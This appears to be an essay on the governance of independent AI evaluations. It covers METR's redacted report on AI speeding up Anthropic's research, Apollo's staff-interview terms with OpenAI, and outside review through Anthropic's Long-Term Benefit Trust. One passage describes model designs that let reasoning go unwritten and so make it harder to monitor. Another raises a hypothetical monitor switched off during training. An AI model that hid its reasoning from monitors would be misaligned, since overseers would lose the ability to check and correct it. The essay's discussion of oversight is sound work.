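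A commercial secret can also be important evidence about risk. Over about 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews for its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup could give others "a roadmap".

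McCandlish's reason is serious, since publishing the methods could increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take part of the argument on trust.

Model architecture raises the same difficulty. Some design changes could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and reports of harder-to-monitor designs at OpenAI were part of the background to the dismissals. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can't see details of its architecture, so while they can still test how much a model's reasoning reveals, they would find it harder to predict whether the next design will reveal less.

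On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms include much of this. Publicly disclosing redactions lets a company protect a secret without hiding that it has done so. This works best when the evaluator can also say how much the missing material matters.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has different rules for staff conversations. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an employee says that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it found the gap, it would not need OpenAI's confirmation.

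This protects the company from false or careless claims more than it protects the employee. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI would infer from a request for confirmation that one of them had probably talked. Apollo could ask about several facts at once to make the source harder to identify. A written promise not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith would help more, particularly after the dismissals.

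A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it agreed with the first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could arrange this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report. If the trust chose the reviewer, that would also partly answer the objection that companies pick their own evaluators.
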